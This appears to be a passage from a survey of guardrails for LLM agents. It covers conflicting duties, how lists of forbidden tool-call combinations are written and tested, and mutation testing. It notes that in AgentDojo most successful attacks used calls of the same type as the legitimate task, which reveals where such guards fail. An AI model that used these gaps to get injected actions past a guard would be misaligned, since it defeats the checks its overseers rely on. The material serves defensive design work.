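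When two duties conflict, refusing to act can still break one of them. Suppose one rule requires an agent to warn customers of a fault within an hour, and another requires it to get approval before writing to customers. If nobody is available to approve the message, blocking it satisfies the second rule but breaks the first. A guard that can only block calls can enforce the second rule but not the first, because it can't make the agent act. Conflict-tolerant logics can represent this situation without making every act obligatory, but somebody still has to rank the two rules or appoint a person to decide.

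### Who writes the list

Muruaga gives a procedure for writing the list. The writer sorts the tools into types, identifies the outcomes to prevent, derives forbidden pairs or sequences from the shortest way of producing each outcome, and calculates what share of the outcomes the list covers. Muruaga's lists for the office tools had full coverage by this measure, but four attacks on office files still succeeded because a pair was missing. The measure counts only the outcomes the writer identified, so it can't reveal any that the writer overlooked.

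His longest list has 15 entries, although the number of minimal forbidden sets can in principle grow very quickly with the number of acts. Coarse types keep the lists short but make the guard less able to tell acts apart. In 14 of the 18 attacks that succeeded in the AgentDojo test, the attacker's call belonged to the same type as the legitimate task. Finer types would separate more of these cases, but there would be more combinations to consider.

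Ravindran and Deochake likewise found that running the solver took almost no effort compared with designing the rules, exceptions and tests. According to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), people write the constraints in most guardrails by hand and in advance, and the guardrails have no record of what the agent has already done in its task. The paper proposes a guard that derives its constraints from the conversation with the user instead. The user then doesn't have to write rules, but misinterpreting the conversation leads to mistakes in the rules.

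To apply a rule about several runs to the scheduling assistant, someone must decide which information the purpose covers and which differences between replies matter. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that these decisions can take substantial human judgement for realistic tasks. Their theorem holds whatever the choices are, but a poor choice makes the comparison flag harmless differences or miss real leaks.

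People who write a list of forbidden combinations tend to test it on the dangers they had in mind, so Ravindran and Deochake recommend using scenarios written by independent authors. They also recommend mutation testing, which means deliberately changing a rule to see whether any test fails. If someone deletes a forbidden combination from the list and no test fails, the tests never covered that combination.
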